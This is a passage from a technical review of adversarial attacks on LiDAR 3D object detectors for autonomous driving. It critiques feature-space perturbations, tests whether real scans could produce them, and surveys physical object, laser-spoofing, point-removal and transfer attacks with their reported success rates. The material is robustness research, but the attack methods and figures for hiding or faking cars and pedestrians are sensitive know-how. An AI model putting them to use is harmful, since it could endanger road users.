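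The paper proposes using N to monitor a vehicle's detector continuously while it drives. This would take longer than the 1.2 to 2.0 milliseconds. To see how the perturbation affects the output, the vehicle would have to run the rest of the detector a second time on the perturbed features and compare the two sets of boxes. Both runs could use the same voxelization and encoding, but the total would probably still be much closer to 80 milliseconds than to 42. The vehicle also has no labels for the scenes it drives through, so the comparison would show only how much the output changes, not whether it becomes less accurate.

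### Results on KITTI

KITTI divides objects into three difficulty levels by how tall they appear in the camera image and how much of them is hidden. The table gives SECOND's AP before and after the attack. The last column gives the average relative drop across the three levels.

| Class | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 88.14 → 87.09 | 77.44 → 77.14 | 74.03 → 74.85 | 0.16% |
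| Pedestrian | 60.00 → 51.25 | 52.96 → 45.79 | 47.79 → 42.36 | 13.16% |
| Cyclist | 81.25 → 71.90 | 66.36 → 55.66 | 61.31 → 52.77 | 13.86% |

The attack lowers SECOND's overall average from 67.70 to 62.09, a drop of 5.61 percentage points. The reported 8.28% is the relative drop, so the mAP ratio, the share of clean accuracy that SECOND keeps under attack, is 91.7%. The largest relative drop is 16.13%, or 10.7 points, for cyclists at the moderate level.

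The attack barely affected car detection on KITTI. AP fell by about one point at the easy level and rose by 0.8 points at the hard level. Abraha and colleagues attribute the rise to noise in the evaluation. If noise can raise AP by 0.8 points, a drop of 0.3 or even 1 point is little evidence of an effect. The attack also can't have moved many car boxes far, since KITTI would count a box that is 28 centimetres off to one side as a miss.

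The drop for cars is so close to zero that ratios between classes are unstable. In different places, the paper describes pedestrians and cyclists as 3 times, 10 to 15 times and nearly 100 times as vulnerable as larger vehicles. The last figure comes from dividing about 13% by 0.16%. If the drop for cars had been 0.5%, which is also close to zero, the ratio would have been below 30.

### Results on nuScenes

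CenterPoint lost accuracy in all ten classes.

| Class | Relative drop | Clean AP | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 68.4% | 65.4 | 20.7 |
| Pedestrian | 31.7% | 83.0 | 56.7 |
| Traffic cone | 29.8% | 63.7 | 44.7 |
| Bicycle | 29.1% | 33.7 | 23.9 |
| Motorcycle | 20.3% | 55.1 | 43.9 |
| Construction vehicle | 11.6% | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Truck | 11.3% | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Trailer | 9.6% | 33.2 | 30.0 |
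| Car | 8.9% | 84.5 | 77.0 |
| Bus | 5.3% | 67.5 | 63.9 |

The headline result is a relative drop of 23.9%, from 55.4 to 42.2 (13.2 percentage points). These scores are almost certainly the ordinary nuScenes mAP, which weights all classes equally, because the unweighted means of the ten classes are 55.4 and 42.1. The paper instead describes them as an average weighted by class frequency. The same table lists an "overall average" that drops by 33.68%, from 57.3 to 38.0, but those values don't match the class means, so 23.9% is the more reliable figure.

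Barriers account for a third of the total drop in mAP, and without them the relative drop would be 18%. Abraha and colleagues suggest that barriers are vulnerable because they are thin and long, but didn't test this.

The losses on nuScenes are unlikely to come mainly from displaced boxes, because its matching rule tolerates much larger shifts than KITTI's. The nuScenes Detection Score supports this. Half of the score comes from mAP and half from errors in the position, size, rotation, velocity and attributes of matched objects. It fell from 64.2 to 56.1, and the drop in mAP accounts for 6.6 of those 8.1 points, so the boxes that still matched were only slightly less accurate. CenterPoint must have missed more objects, given real ones lower confidence scores or reported more false ones, but AP doesn't separate these effects.

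Abraha and colleagues conclude that smaller objects are more vulnerable. Pedestrians, two-wheelers and cones did generally lose more accuracy than motor vehicles, but the pattern does not hold within those groups. Cars lost less accuracy than trucks, trailers and construction vehicles, despite being smaller, and on KITTI cyclists lost slightly more than pedestrians. Small objects also return fewer laser points, so the number of occupied voxels may matter more than physical size. Comparing objects of the same class at different distances could help separate the two effects.

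It is also unclear why CenterPoint lost more than SECOND, because the detector, dataset, number of classes, matching rule and training settings all differed. The paper mentions the sparser scans and busier scenes of nuScenes as possible reasons. Running both detectors on the same dataset would at least separate the effect of the model from that of the data.

A point attack can reduce CenterPoint's AP far more than N does. Chandorkar and colleagues attacked CenterPoint on nuScenes, in the same codebase, by shifting points to lower the detector's confidence. AP fell by 65.5% for cars, compared with 8.88% under N. It fell by 85.8% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as a group, while N reduced AP for the three corresponding classes by 20% to 32%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two attacks have different limits and shifted points can enter other voxels, but it does show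 that N's results are far from the worst case for this detector. Chandorkar and colleagues tested five attacks, but N wasn't one of them.

### How small are the changes?

The paper reports the size of the perturbations as a percentage of the size of the original features.

| | SECOND on KITTI | CenterPoint on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.088% | 0.045% |
| 99th percentile | 0.410% | 0.085% |
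| Maximum | 0.604% | 0.092% |
| Mean, converted for objects 10 to 30 m away | 0.9–2.6 cm | 0.5–1.4 cm |

The last row converts the percentage to a length by multiplying it by the distance to the object. The average change on KITTI is about as large as the scanner's error of 2 centimetres. The maximum change corresponds to 6 to 18 centimetres at the same distances, well above that error. Training limited each perturbation on KITTI to 20 centimetres. Size alone does not determine whether a real scan could contain such changes.

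The percentages make the perturbations look smaller than they are, because most of a feature's magnitude is its distance from the sensor. In the pedestrian example, the perturbation is 0.27% of the feature, although the intensity changes by a tenth. If the pedestrian stood three times as far away, the same perturbation would be about 0.09%.

The norm also adds metres to intensity, which has no unit of length. KITTI records intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.2 lets intensity change by a fifth of its range. A position change of 0.2 metres is tiny compared with a detection range of about 70 metres. The paper says that N keeps changes in intensity small on KITTI, but it doesn't report the coordinates and the intensity separately, so the 0.9 to 2.6 centimetres may not be a distance the points moved.

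### Why did it work better than gradient attacks?

Zhang and colleagues also perturbed SECOND's mean-encoder features on KITTI while keeping the voxels in place. Their attacks lowered the mAP by at most 1.6%, about a fifth of the drop that N caused.

| | Gradient attacks | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed | averaged x, y, z | averaged x, y, z and intensity |
| How the changes are chosen | up to 40 gradient steps for each scan | one rule for all scans |
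| Limit | 10 cm per point | 0.2 per voxel |
| Clean mAP | 69.64 | 67.70 |
| mAP ratio under attack | 98.4% or higher | 91.7% |

This result is surprising because a search for each scan should beat a fixed rule. Gradient masking can't explain it, because the gradient is accurate for small moves when the voxels stay fixed.

The difference in intensity seems the most plausible explanation. Pedestrians and cyclists have few points, so the detector may rely more on how brightly they reflect the laser. Cars have a large, distinctive outline in the occupied voxels, which neither attack can change. That would fit the KITTI results, where N had almost no effect on cars. This is a guess, since neither paper tested changes to intensity alone.

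Points may also have moved less than the limits allowed. For the re-voxelized version of their PGD attack on SECOND, Zhang and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.0125. This is the average distance from each changed point to the nearest original point, plus the average distance from each original point to the nearest changed point. If the unit is metres, each average is about 6 millimetres. A moved point can land beside a different original point, so the actual movements may have been larger, but many points probably moved much less than the 10-centimetre limit. If the same is true of the version without re-voxelization, N's average change may not have been smaller than theirs after all.

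Training may also explain part of the gap. N learned from thousands of scans, while each gradient attack starts from scratch and takes at most 40 steps, so it can miss perturbations that longer training finds. However, 40 steps with a correct gradient would normally be enough to do noticeable damage if perturbing the coordinates alone could cause it.

Finally, the two groups used separately trained versions of SECOND, and their scores may combine KITTI's difficulty levels differently. At the moderate level alone, N's drop in mAP is 9.2% instead of 8.28%, so the choice of level wouldn't remove the gap, but a change in the detector during N's training might explain it. Running PGD on the version of SECOND that N attacked, once with intensity fixed and once with intensity allowed to vary, would test most of these explanations, but Abraha and colleagues didn't compare N with any other attack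 on the same detector.

They also report no test with random noise, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in AP comes from the directions that N learned. For each scan, they could have replaced N's output with random perturbations of the same average size in each channel. If pedestrians had still lost 13% of their AP, that would suggest the detector is sensitive to small errors in general, not specifically to adversarial ones. Random noise had no effect within the attack limit in the experiments with shared feature maps, but those experiments perturbed learned features in a different detector.

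Both detectors were also undefended. Abraha and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, might reduce the effect. Retraining the detectors without intensity as an input would be a simpler check. If the losses for pedestrians and cyclists then disappeared, that would support the idea that N works mainly through intensity.

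## Could a real LiDAR scan produce the perturbed features?

A perturbation is realizable only if some possible scan would make the encoder output the changed features. Whether such a scan exists depends on the encoder, the size of the voxels and the directions in which a laser point can move. Abraha and colleagues present their perturbations as physically plausible because most are no larger than the scanner's error, but small size alone doesn't show that such a scan exists.

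### Averages outside their own voxel

With a mean encoder, moving all n points in a voxel by the same vector s moves their average F by s as well:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i+s)=F+s.$$

Shifting every point in the voxel by the same amount gives the perturbed average position, as long as no point crosses a voxel wall. If a point would cross, it can move less while the others move more, so any average inside the voxel is possible in principle. An average outside the voxel is impossible because all the points being averaged lie inside it.

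Abraha and colleagues don't give their voxel size. They report 15,000 to 20,000 non-empty voxels in a KITTI scan, three to four times as many as in VoxelNet's grid, so their voxels must be smaller than VoxelNet's. SECOND's usual setting on KITTI is 5 × 5 × 10 cm. A voxel that size has a diagonal of 12.2 cm, so a shift of 20 cm, the limit during training, would move the average out of the voxel in any direction.

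The largest perturbation on KITTI corresponds to a shift of 6 centimetres for an object 10 metres away and 18 centimetres for one 30 metres away. An 18-centimetre shift can't fit in the voxel, and a 6-centimetre shift fits only if it is steep or diagonal. A perturbation that mostly changes intensity would be an exception, because intensity doesn't affect which voxel a point falls in.

Even typical perturbations often fail this test. The mean perturbation on KITTI is 0.9 centimetres at 10 metres and 2.6 centimetres at 30 metres. If the average is equally likely to be anywhere in the voxel and the perturbation shifts it horizontally, parallel to a voxel wall, these shifts move it outside the voxel in 18% and 52% of cases, respectively.

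The nuScenes perturbations are more plausible. Their maximum is 0.9 to 2.8 centimetres at the same distances, and CenterPoint's voxels on that dataset are normally 7.5 or 10 centimetres wide, so most of the shifted averages would stay inside their voxels. The attack still did more damage on nuScenes than on KITTI.

### A laser point moves only along its beam

The scanner's error of about 2 centimetres is an error in range. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the beam, a range error Δr moves the point by Δr·u, which is along the beam and not sideways. Comparing the length of a perturbation with the sensor's accuracy ignores the perturbation's direction.

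In the earlier example of a voxel on a pedestrian, the average was at (12.03, −2.41, −0.62) and the perturbation shifted it by s = (0.012, −0.008, 0.004). The beam to that position has the direction u = (0.979, −0.196, −0.050). The two parts of the shift are

$$|s\cdot u| = 1.3\text{ cm along the beam},\qquad \sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2-(s\cdot u)^2} = 0.7\text{ cm across it}.$$

A range error can produce the part of a perturbation that lies along the beam, but not the part perpendicular to it. If the perturbations pointed in random directions, on average only half of a perturbation's length would lie along the beam.

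Even with several points in the voxel, their average can barely move sideways, because the beams are almost parallel. At 20 metres, two beams that hit the same small voxel are at most about 0.35 degrees apart. To shift the average of two points sideways by a centimetre, one would have to move more than 3 metres towards the sensor and the other the same distance away from it, which would put both far outside the voxel.

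The laser's firing angles can also vary slightly from one turn to the next, which moves points sideways. But neighbouring points move together, so this doesn't allow a separate shift for each voxel.

A point that moves along its beam can also cross into another voxel, which may leave the first voxel empty and fill the second. Abraha and colleagues' network cannot empty or fill voxels, although SECOND seems to rely mainly on which voxels are occupied.

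### Counting directions in a learned encoder

The features in Zhou and Tuzel's VoxelNet are harder to reproduce with points. Each point has four free numbers, its three coordinates and its intensity. The encoder also receives the point's three offsets from the centroid, but these are computed from the coordinates. A voxel with n points therefore has 4n free numbers, while the encoder outputs 128.

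The encoder consists of weighted sums, fixed rescaling, ReLUs and maxima, so small changes to the four input values of each of a voxel's n points can move its output in at most 4n independent directions. With fewer than 32 points, 4n is less than 128, the dimension of the feature space, so almost every direction in that space is unreachable. If only each point's range and intensity can change, the limit falls to 2n.

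| Points in the voxel | Reachable directions, points move freely | Reachable directions, only range and intensity change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 8 of 128 | at most 4 of 128 |
| 10 | at most 40 | at most 20 |
| 32 | at most 128 | at most 64 |
| 35 (VoxelNet's cap for cars) | at most 128 | at most 70 |

VoxelNet's occupied voxels contain about two points on average. For a random perturbation to such a voxel's feature, only about a sixteenth of the perturbation's squared length, or a quarter of its length, lies in directions the feature can move when the points change. Even in a full voxel, changing only the points' range and intensity can't move the feature in every direction.

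The ReLU in the last layer also prevents any scan from producing a VoxelNet feature with a negative entry. If 64 of the 128 entries are zero and a perturbation raises or lowers each of them at random, the chance that none becomes negative is 1 in 2⁶⁴. An attacker could remove the negative entries by clipping the perturbed feature at zero, but this would not add any directions that a scan can reach.

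PointPillars has the same problem to a lesser degree. Each pillar's feature has 64 entries, and a pillar with fewer than 16 points has fewer adjustable values than that, even if every point's position and intensity can change freely. If only range and intensity can change, the threshold rises to 32 points.

It would take an experiment to find out how much of an attack's damage would remain if the attacker kept only the part of the perturbation that real points can produce, since this doesn't show it. The detector may respond mostly to changes that points can produce, because real scans vary in those directions and training adapts the later layers to them.

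### What a direct feature attack measures

A direct feature attack measures how sensitive the layers after the encoder are, including to features that the encoder never produces. The strongest possible attack also sets an upper bound on the effect of changing the points in a scan, but only if the same voxels stay occupied and the features change by no more than the attack's limit.

Abraha and colleagues found an 8% loss on KITTI, but a real scan might cause a larger one, because a trained network isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation. It's also possible that no real scan could cause a loss that large.

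The paper calls the step from digital to physical attacks an open challenge and mentions occlusion, viewpoint and environmental factors. A useful first test, requiring no hardware, would be to move the points in each voxel by the part of the perturbation that lies along the beam, re-voxelize the cloud and run the detector again. The remaining loss in accuracy would show how much of the attack works through range errors.

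These limits don't apply when a vehicle receives features by radio, because no scan has to produce them. An attacker who can only reach the detector through its sensor can place objects in the scene or interfere with the laser returns. Both methods work largely by changing which voxels contain points.

### Objects with optimized shapes

Placing a physical object in the scene always gives a point cloud that a real scan could produce, because the object's points lie where laser beams meet its surface. Cao and colleagues took the beam directions from a recorded scan, calculated where each beam would hit their object and deleted the background points behind it. They optimized the object's shape over many positions and orientations so that Apollo would fail to detect it. In simulation, Apollo missed the object at 96 of 100 new positions within 50 centimetres of the original, and at 91 of 100 between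 50 centimetres and a metre away.

They then 3D-printed the object and drove past it with a LiDAR of the type used for KITTI. Apollo detected it in none of the 36 frames, but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18. The test was small, and successive frames from one drive are not independent. It also used a small object designed to evade detection, not a car. Apollo's detector used hand-crafted features of vertical cells instead of a voxel encoder like VoxelNet's.

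In their 2020 study, Tu and colleagues looked for one shape that would hide any car carrying it on its roof. They started from a sphere 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high, and inserted the simulated object into KITTI scans. Using a gradient-free search, they hid 77% of cars from PIXOR, a detector whose voxels record only whether they are occupied. The rate was 58% for PointPillars and 32% for PointRCNN, which uses raw points.

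The rates alone don't show whether the voxel features caused the difference, because these detectors differ in many ways. But Tu and colleagues also replaced PIXOR's occupancy voxels with learned pillar features and kept the rest of the network the same. That version was much harder to attack, which is good evidence that the encoding affects robustness.

Tu and colleagues also tried ordinary cargo. A couch on the roof hid 23% of cars from PIXOR without any optimization, and 69% when the attack could move each corner of the couch's surface model by up to 3 centimetres. They didn't build or scan any of these objects.

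The 2025 re-examination by Cheng and colleagues covers more voxel-based detectors and compares each optimized object with a plain sphere. They optimized the shapes on KITTI and also tested them in scans from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives the relative loss in 3D AP for cars. PV-RCNN combines voxels with raw points.

| Detector | KITTI, plain sphere | KITTI, optimized | CARLA, plain sphere | CARLA, optimized |
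|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |

The optimized shapes caused larger losses than the sphere for every detector on KITTI, but had no advantage against the three detectors that use voxels in CARLA. Most of the loss in CARLA seems to come from having any large object on the roof, which the detectors had rarely seen in training. Without the sphere as a baseline, SECOND's 46% loss would have looked like a successful transfer of the attack.

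PointPillars performed differently in CARLA, where its mAP in a scenario with another car cutting in was 0.61 with no object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with an optimized shape. Cheng and colleagues set all intensities to zero, so these results reflect only the effect of geometry.

They also 3D-printed an object and placed it on a small real car, but this demonstration was outside their formal protocol and they give no success rate for it. The evidence that optimized objects work against voxel-based detectors therefore comes almost entirely from simulation.

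### Points that a laser adds

An attacker can also shine a laser at the sensor so that it records returns from surfaces that don't exist. Yang, Cheng and colleagues built the sensor's geometry into such an attack in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*. Each added point must lie on one of the scanner's beams, with at most one added point per beam. The beam's two angles are fixed, so the optimization changes only the point's distance from the sensor.

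A simulated attack on KITTI used fewer than 100 added points and full access to the detector. To hide an object, the attack placed the points in the space above that object.

| Detector | Cars hidden | Pedestrians hidden | Cars invented | Pedestrians invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 84% | 100% | 29% | 22% |
| SECOND | 51% | 51% | 18% | 99% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that hiding works better against PointPillars than against SECOND because the two detectors encode points differently. In PointPillars, a point above a car can fall into the same pillar as the car's own points and change their shared feature. In SECOND, a point well above the car falls into a different voxel, so it can affect the car's detection only through the later convolutions.

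The researchers guess that making the detector report a nonexistent car is difficult because their attack starts with points scattered throughout the box, while a real scan captures only a car's surfaces. Pedestrians fill their boxes more evenly. The difficulty probably comes more from the starting arrangement than from a lasting weakness of the attack.

### Recorded cars and missing returns

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by inserting points from real cars. Their benchmark simulates attacks on Waymo's validation drives and contains more than 460,000 point clouds. For an injection attack, they place up to 1,000 points from a recorded car in another scene, 15 to 20 metres ahead. They sort the points by beam and remove any that another surface would block. They insert the points before voxelization, so the detector's own encoder computes every resulting feature.

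The removal attack deletes 98% of the points in a 40-degree sector around a real vehicle, or 90% in a 60-degree sector. These percentages come from another team's tests with laser hardware. Both attacks alternate between 32 frames on and 32 frames off, or about 3 seconds each. The attacker needs no access to the detector.

The table gives success rates for some of the nine detectors. CenterFormer and DSVT combine voxels with a transformer. MSF refines CenterPoint's boxes with points from earlier frames. The injected cars have 500 to 1,000 points.

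| Detector | Invented car moves with the victim | Invented car stands still | Real vehicle hidden, 98% of points removed | Real vehicle hidden, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 10% | 32% | 95% | 77% |
| CenterFormer | 20% | 34% | 95% | 73% |
| DSVT | 28% | 37% | 93% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, 4 frames | 29% | 45% | 84% | 59% |
| MSF, 8 frames | 39% | 54% | 82% | 54% |

The high removal rates don't imply a special weakness in the voxel features, because a single-frame detector has almost nothing to detect when nearly all of a car's voxels are empty. More surprisingly, CenterPoint still found about a quarter of the vehicles when 10% of the points remained.

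The removal rates also cover only frames in which the simulated attack fired. The hardware sometimes fails to fire, so an attacker would hide the vehicle in a smaller share of all frames. A vehicle counts as hidden if no box reaches an IoU of 0.7, even if the detector still outputs a displaced box for it.

Injection is less reliable, but in most settings at least a fifth of the false detections had a confidence above 0.7, so raising the threshold would not remove them all. The attack barely changes mAP, the usual accuracy score, because one extra car per scene hardly affects an average over thousands of real ones. CenterPoint's mAP fell from 65.7 to 65.2 when it detected a third of the stationary injected cars.

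Detectors with better clean accuracy generally resisted removal attacks better but injection attacks worse. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that the weakness to injection comes from a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scans, which would teach the detector to accept inserted cars like those in their attack. They didn't test this by training the same detector without the method.

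ATLAS is a simulation, and the researchers leave tests with laser hardware to future work. But they cite earlier physical attacks on voxel-based detectors. One of these, PLA-LiDAR, injected up to 4,200 points and produced false-detection rates of 51% to 98% on PointPillars and SECOND. These results are stronger evidence of a practical threat to such detectors than any of the perturbations added directly to their features.

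### Removing only the most important parts of a car

Removing every return from a car takes a wide attack, which can overheat the laser equipment. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) ask whether a narrower attack would be enough. They divide the scan into frustums, wedges one degree wide with their tip at the sensor, and attack the ones that most affect the detector's output.

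The attacker uses integrated gradients to find which parts of a typical car contribute most to its detection. The attacker moves a car's points in 25 steps from a fixed corner to their real positions, calculates at each step how much every point affects the detection, and adds up the results. Averaging over many scenes gives a saliency map, a 64 × 32 grid showing how much each part contributes. The attacker calculates this map in advance and needs no new gradients for each scan.

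The attack then removes the points in the chosen wedges or shifts them along their beams. On nuScenes, attacking 20 wedges hid 96.6% of cars, compared with 78.3% and 73.5% for simulated versions of two earlier attacks that don't use a map. The map-guided attack matched the earlier ones' success with half as many wedges on nuScenes and three quarters as many on KITTI. For pedestrians on KITTI, attacking three wedges hid 97%.

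The main tests used cars 5 to 8 metres ahead. From 6.5 metres, the back of a car 1.6 metres wide spans only about 14 degrees, so the attack's twenty wedges could cover all of it. The pedestrian results and the reductions relative to the earlier attacks are better evidence that detectors depend on a few regions.

The attack had about the same effect whether it removed the points or shifted them. Either change can empty the voxels on the car's surface, which fits the other evidence that occupancy matters most.

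Saliency maps from one detector also worked against another. With 30 wedges on KITTI, a map from PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, while SECOND's own map hid 88.1%. This fits the earlier evidence from transferred points that SECOND's own gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, although the saliency maps use those gradients differently.

You and colleagues tested only PointPillars and SECOND, used only recorded scans, and haven't yet tried the map with a real laser. They did simulate some limits of real equipment. With aiming errors of up to 4 degrees, about the largest that earlier hardware tests imply at these distances, the success rate for cars stayed above 94%. With the removal rates measured at 50 kilometres an hour, three wedges guided by the map hid 92.7% of pedestrians, compared with 67.4% without it.

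## Do attacks aimed at internal features work, and which detectors are most fragile?

Attacks that change points to disturb a detector's internal features work. In one test on Waymo, such an attack cut a detector's average precision for cars by 82%. But when the attacker has full access to the detector, attacks aimed at its output usually do more damage. Attackers target features mainly so that the attack will transfer to detectors they have never seen.

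It is harder to tell which detectors are most fragile, because two large comparisons found nearly opposite results. In one, shifting the points almost disables PointPillars, while most voxel-based detectors keep well over half their accuracy. In the other, shifting the points barely affects PointPillars, but two voxel-based detectors lose most of their car detections on Waymo.

### A loss on features instead of boxes

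A simple feature-aimed loss multiplies each feature by its importance and adds up the results:

$$K(X')=\sum_j G_j\,A_j(X').$$

Here A_j(X′) is the value of feature j at an internal layer when the detector processes the changed points X′. The weight G_j is the slope of the object's score with respect to that feature, so G_j is positive if the feature supports the detection and negative if the feature counts against it. The attacker moves the points to make K as small as possible.

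Suppose three features at a car's location have the values 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and the weights 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6. K is then 2.2. If the attack halves the first feature and raises the third to 1.5, K falls to 0.4. Changing the second feature would barely affect K because its weight is so small.

Long and colleagues' 2025 attack on LiDAR detectors targets internal features, suppressing important ones and amplifying unimportant ones. Chandorkar and colleagues class it as "non-end-to-end" because its loss is computed inside the detector rather than from the final boxes.

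For very small changes, minimising K has the same effect as an end-to-end attack on the score, because the weights are the score's gradients. The two attacks diverge as the changes grow. The end-to-end attack recalculates the gradients at every step, so it adapts to the detector's last layers. Minimising K with weights calculated only once depends less on those layers. This probably makes the attack weaker against the detector it was computed on, but may make it more effective against others.

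Attacking internal features doesn't solve the problem of weak gradients through voxels, because the gradient of K still has to pass back through the encoder to reach the points.

### One perturbation for every scan

Cai and colleagues combine a feature-aimed loss with a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and applies to any scan. This is simple for images, because they share a pixel grid and the attacker can store one change per pixel. The same approach doesn't carry over directly to LiDAR, because the number and positions of the points change from scan to scan.

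Storing the perturbation in voxel units avoids this problem, because each cell of a grid holds a shift and the attack can look up the shift for any point from its position. The grid is part of the attack, so it doesn't have to match the detector's voxels, and the detector doesn't need to use voxels at all. Cai and colleagues say their perturbation can adapt to scenes of different sizes and to detectors that represent points differently.

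Cai and colleagues use a training objective that suppresses detections and disrupts shallow layers. It also includes a loss on the layer activations that reduces the backbone's significant features, meaning the strong responses that help later layers find objects. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks on several detectors and large datasets.

A universal perturbation applies the same shift at a given place whether the points there belong to a car or a hedge. The network that Abraha and colleagues trained has a similar limitation.

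### Why damaged features may transfer

Two detectors trained to find cars have different weights, but both have to recognise the same shapes. If they rely on the same parts of a car, damaging the features for those parts should harm both. An attack on the output may instead exploit a quirk in one detector's last layers that the other doesn't share.

The clearest experiment on this idea comes from object classification. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the 200 points that mattered most to each of several classifiers largely overlapped. For an aeroplane, these points lay on the nose, wings and tail. The researchers then added a term like K to an ordinary attack and tested the changed points on classifiers the attack had not used.

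The feature term made the attack much more effective against other networks. Without it, points crafted on PointNet fooled two versions of PointNet++ in 13% and 15% of cases, and DGCNN, a graph-based network, in 0.2%. With it, under the same size limit, the rates were 73%, 82% and 38%.

With DGCNN as the source model, attacks transferred best when they targeted the second convolutional layer. Pang and colleagues explain that the first layer has not yet learned the critical features, while later layers are too specific to the source model. This gives some support to Cai and colleagues' choice of shallow layers, although "shallow" may mean something different in a detector with sparse convolutions.

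Points crafted to fool PointNet also fooled one version of PointNet++ in 73% of cases, but points crafted to fool that version fooled PointNet in only 18%. All the networks tested took raw points as input, and each point cloud contained a single object. The results therefore don't show that the method works on voxel-based detectors, which have to find objects in a whole scene.

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) presents a related attack, CoSA, which encodes the point cloud into a sparse representation and restricts the perturbation to a compact subspace. The attack is based on the hypothesis that different models share the structures this subspace describes.

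Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for LiDAR detectors from experiments that removed 2% of a scan's points. In each of ten rounds, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each point's position and removed the points with the largest gradients. One of the detectors they tested was PDV, a voxel-based model that counts the points inside each proposed box. Removing the points that mattered most to PDV left it with 48% of its clean mAP and left seven other detectors with 44% to 53%.

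Those seven detectors lost less, keeping 58% to 68%, when Zhang and colleagues chose the points using each detector's own gradients. The points chosen using PDV's gradients were evidently ones that all the detectors relied on. The experiment attacked the output, so it doesn't test feature-aimed losses, but it supports the assumption that different detectors depend on the same parts of a scene.

### Four detectors and five attacks

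Chandorkar and colleagues compared Long's attack with four others on nuScenes and Waymo. One shifts points, one adds them, one removes them, and the fourth, LiDAttack, is a black-box method. They tested the attacks on two voxel-based detectors, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, and two pillar-based detectors, PillarNeSt and PointPillars.

The table gives the relative loss of AP on nuScenes, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for cars, and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together.

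| Detector | Feature-aimed | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 16.6 / 41.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 17.5 / 30.1 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| PillarNeSt | 8.0 / 19.4 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| PointPillars | 8.6 / 26.1 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

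The feature-aimed attack did less damage than shifting points in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is PointPillars on pedestrians and riders, where the difference is small. This is expected if the attacker has the target's gradients, as appears to be the case here, because an attack on the output optimises something much closer to AP. The result provides little evidence about how well the attack transfers to other detectors, which is its intended strength.

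AP also understates what the feature-aimed attack did to cars. FocalFormer3D's confidence scores for cars fell by 37%, more than twice the loss in AP, and confidence also fell by more than AP for the other three detectors. AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, so it hardly changes if all the scores fall together. But a vehicle that ignores boxes scoring below a fixed threshold would miss some of those cars.

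Chandorkar and colleagues also measured how often an attack pushed a detected object's confidence below 0.15. On average across the detectors, the feature-aimed attack did this for 48% of objects, about as often as attacks that added or removed points. Attacks that shifted points did it for 70%.

**Most of the additional errors were missed objects.** Even FocalFormer3D, which is designed to reduce misses, missed many objects when the attack shifted points. Chandorkar and colleagues suspect this is because its transformer lets changes far from an object affect that object's features, but they didn't test a version without the transformer. The objects that CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D still found under the feature-aimed attack had fairly accurate boxes, so the attack seems to have suppressed detections more than it shifted their boxes.

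The point-shifting and feature-aimed attacks succeeded about as often on objects within 20 metres of the sensor as on those 35 to 50 metres away, even though nearby objects have many more points. With the other attacks, nearby objects were generally harder to hide.

Detectors usually lost more AP on pedestrians and riders than on cars, as they did under Abraha and colleagues' feature perturbations. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that pillar-based detectors are sensitive to points added around a pedestrian because a pedestrian fills only a few pillars. This explanation fits PillarNeSt's results but can't be complete, because PointPillars lost far more AP on cars than on pedestrians and riders under the same attack.

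They also conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, since LiDAttack never reduced AP by more than 2.6%. One weak attack is little evidence for this. Transferred points, which are also a black-box attack, halved the accuracy of several detectors on KITTI.

### The Waymo results

On Waymo, the gap between voxel-based and pillar-based detectors was even wider. Shifting points reduced car AP by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, which use voxels, but by 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars, which use pillars. The attack on internal features reduced car AP by 82.1% for one of the voxel-based detectors, so it can come close to the strongest attack in the comparison.

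Waymo's scans are much denser than those of nuScenes. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that density doesn't protect a detector, and argue that dense scans may give an attacker more shape to manipulate. Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite from tests on KITTI and Waymo. Under the same attack and limit, PDV kept 61.6% of its mAP on KITTI and 84.4% on Waymo. They attribute the difference to Waymo's higher resolution.

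Neither comparison isolates the effect of density. Waymo's training set has more than 40 times as many scans as KITTI's, which could also have made PDV more robust. The difference between nuScenes and Waymo may be partly due to Waymo's stricter rule for matching boxes.

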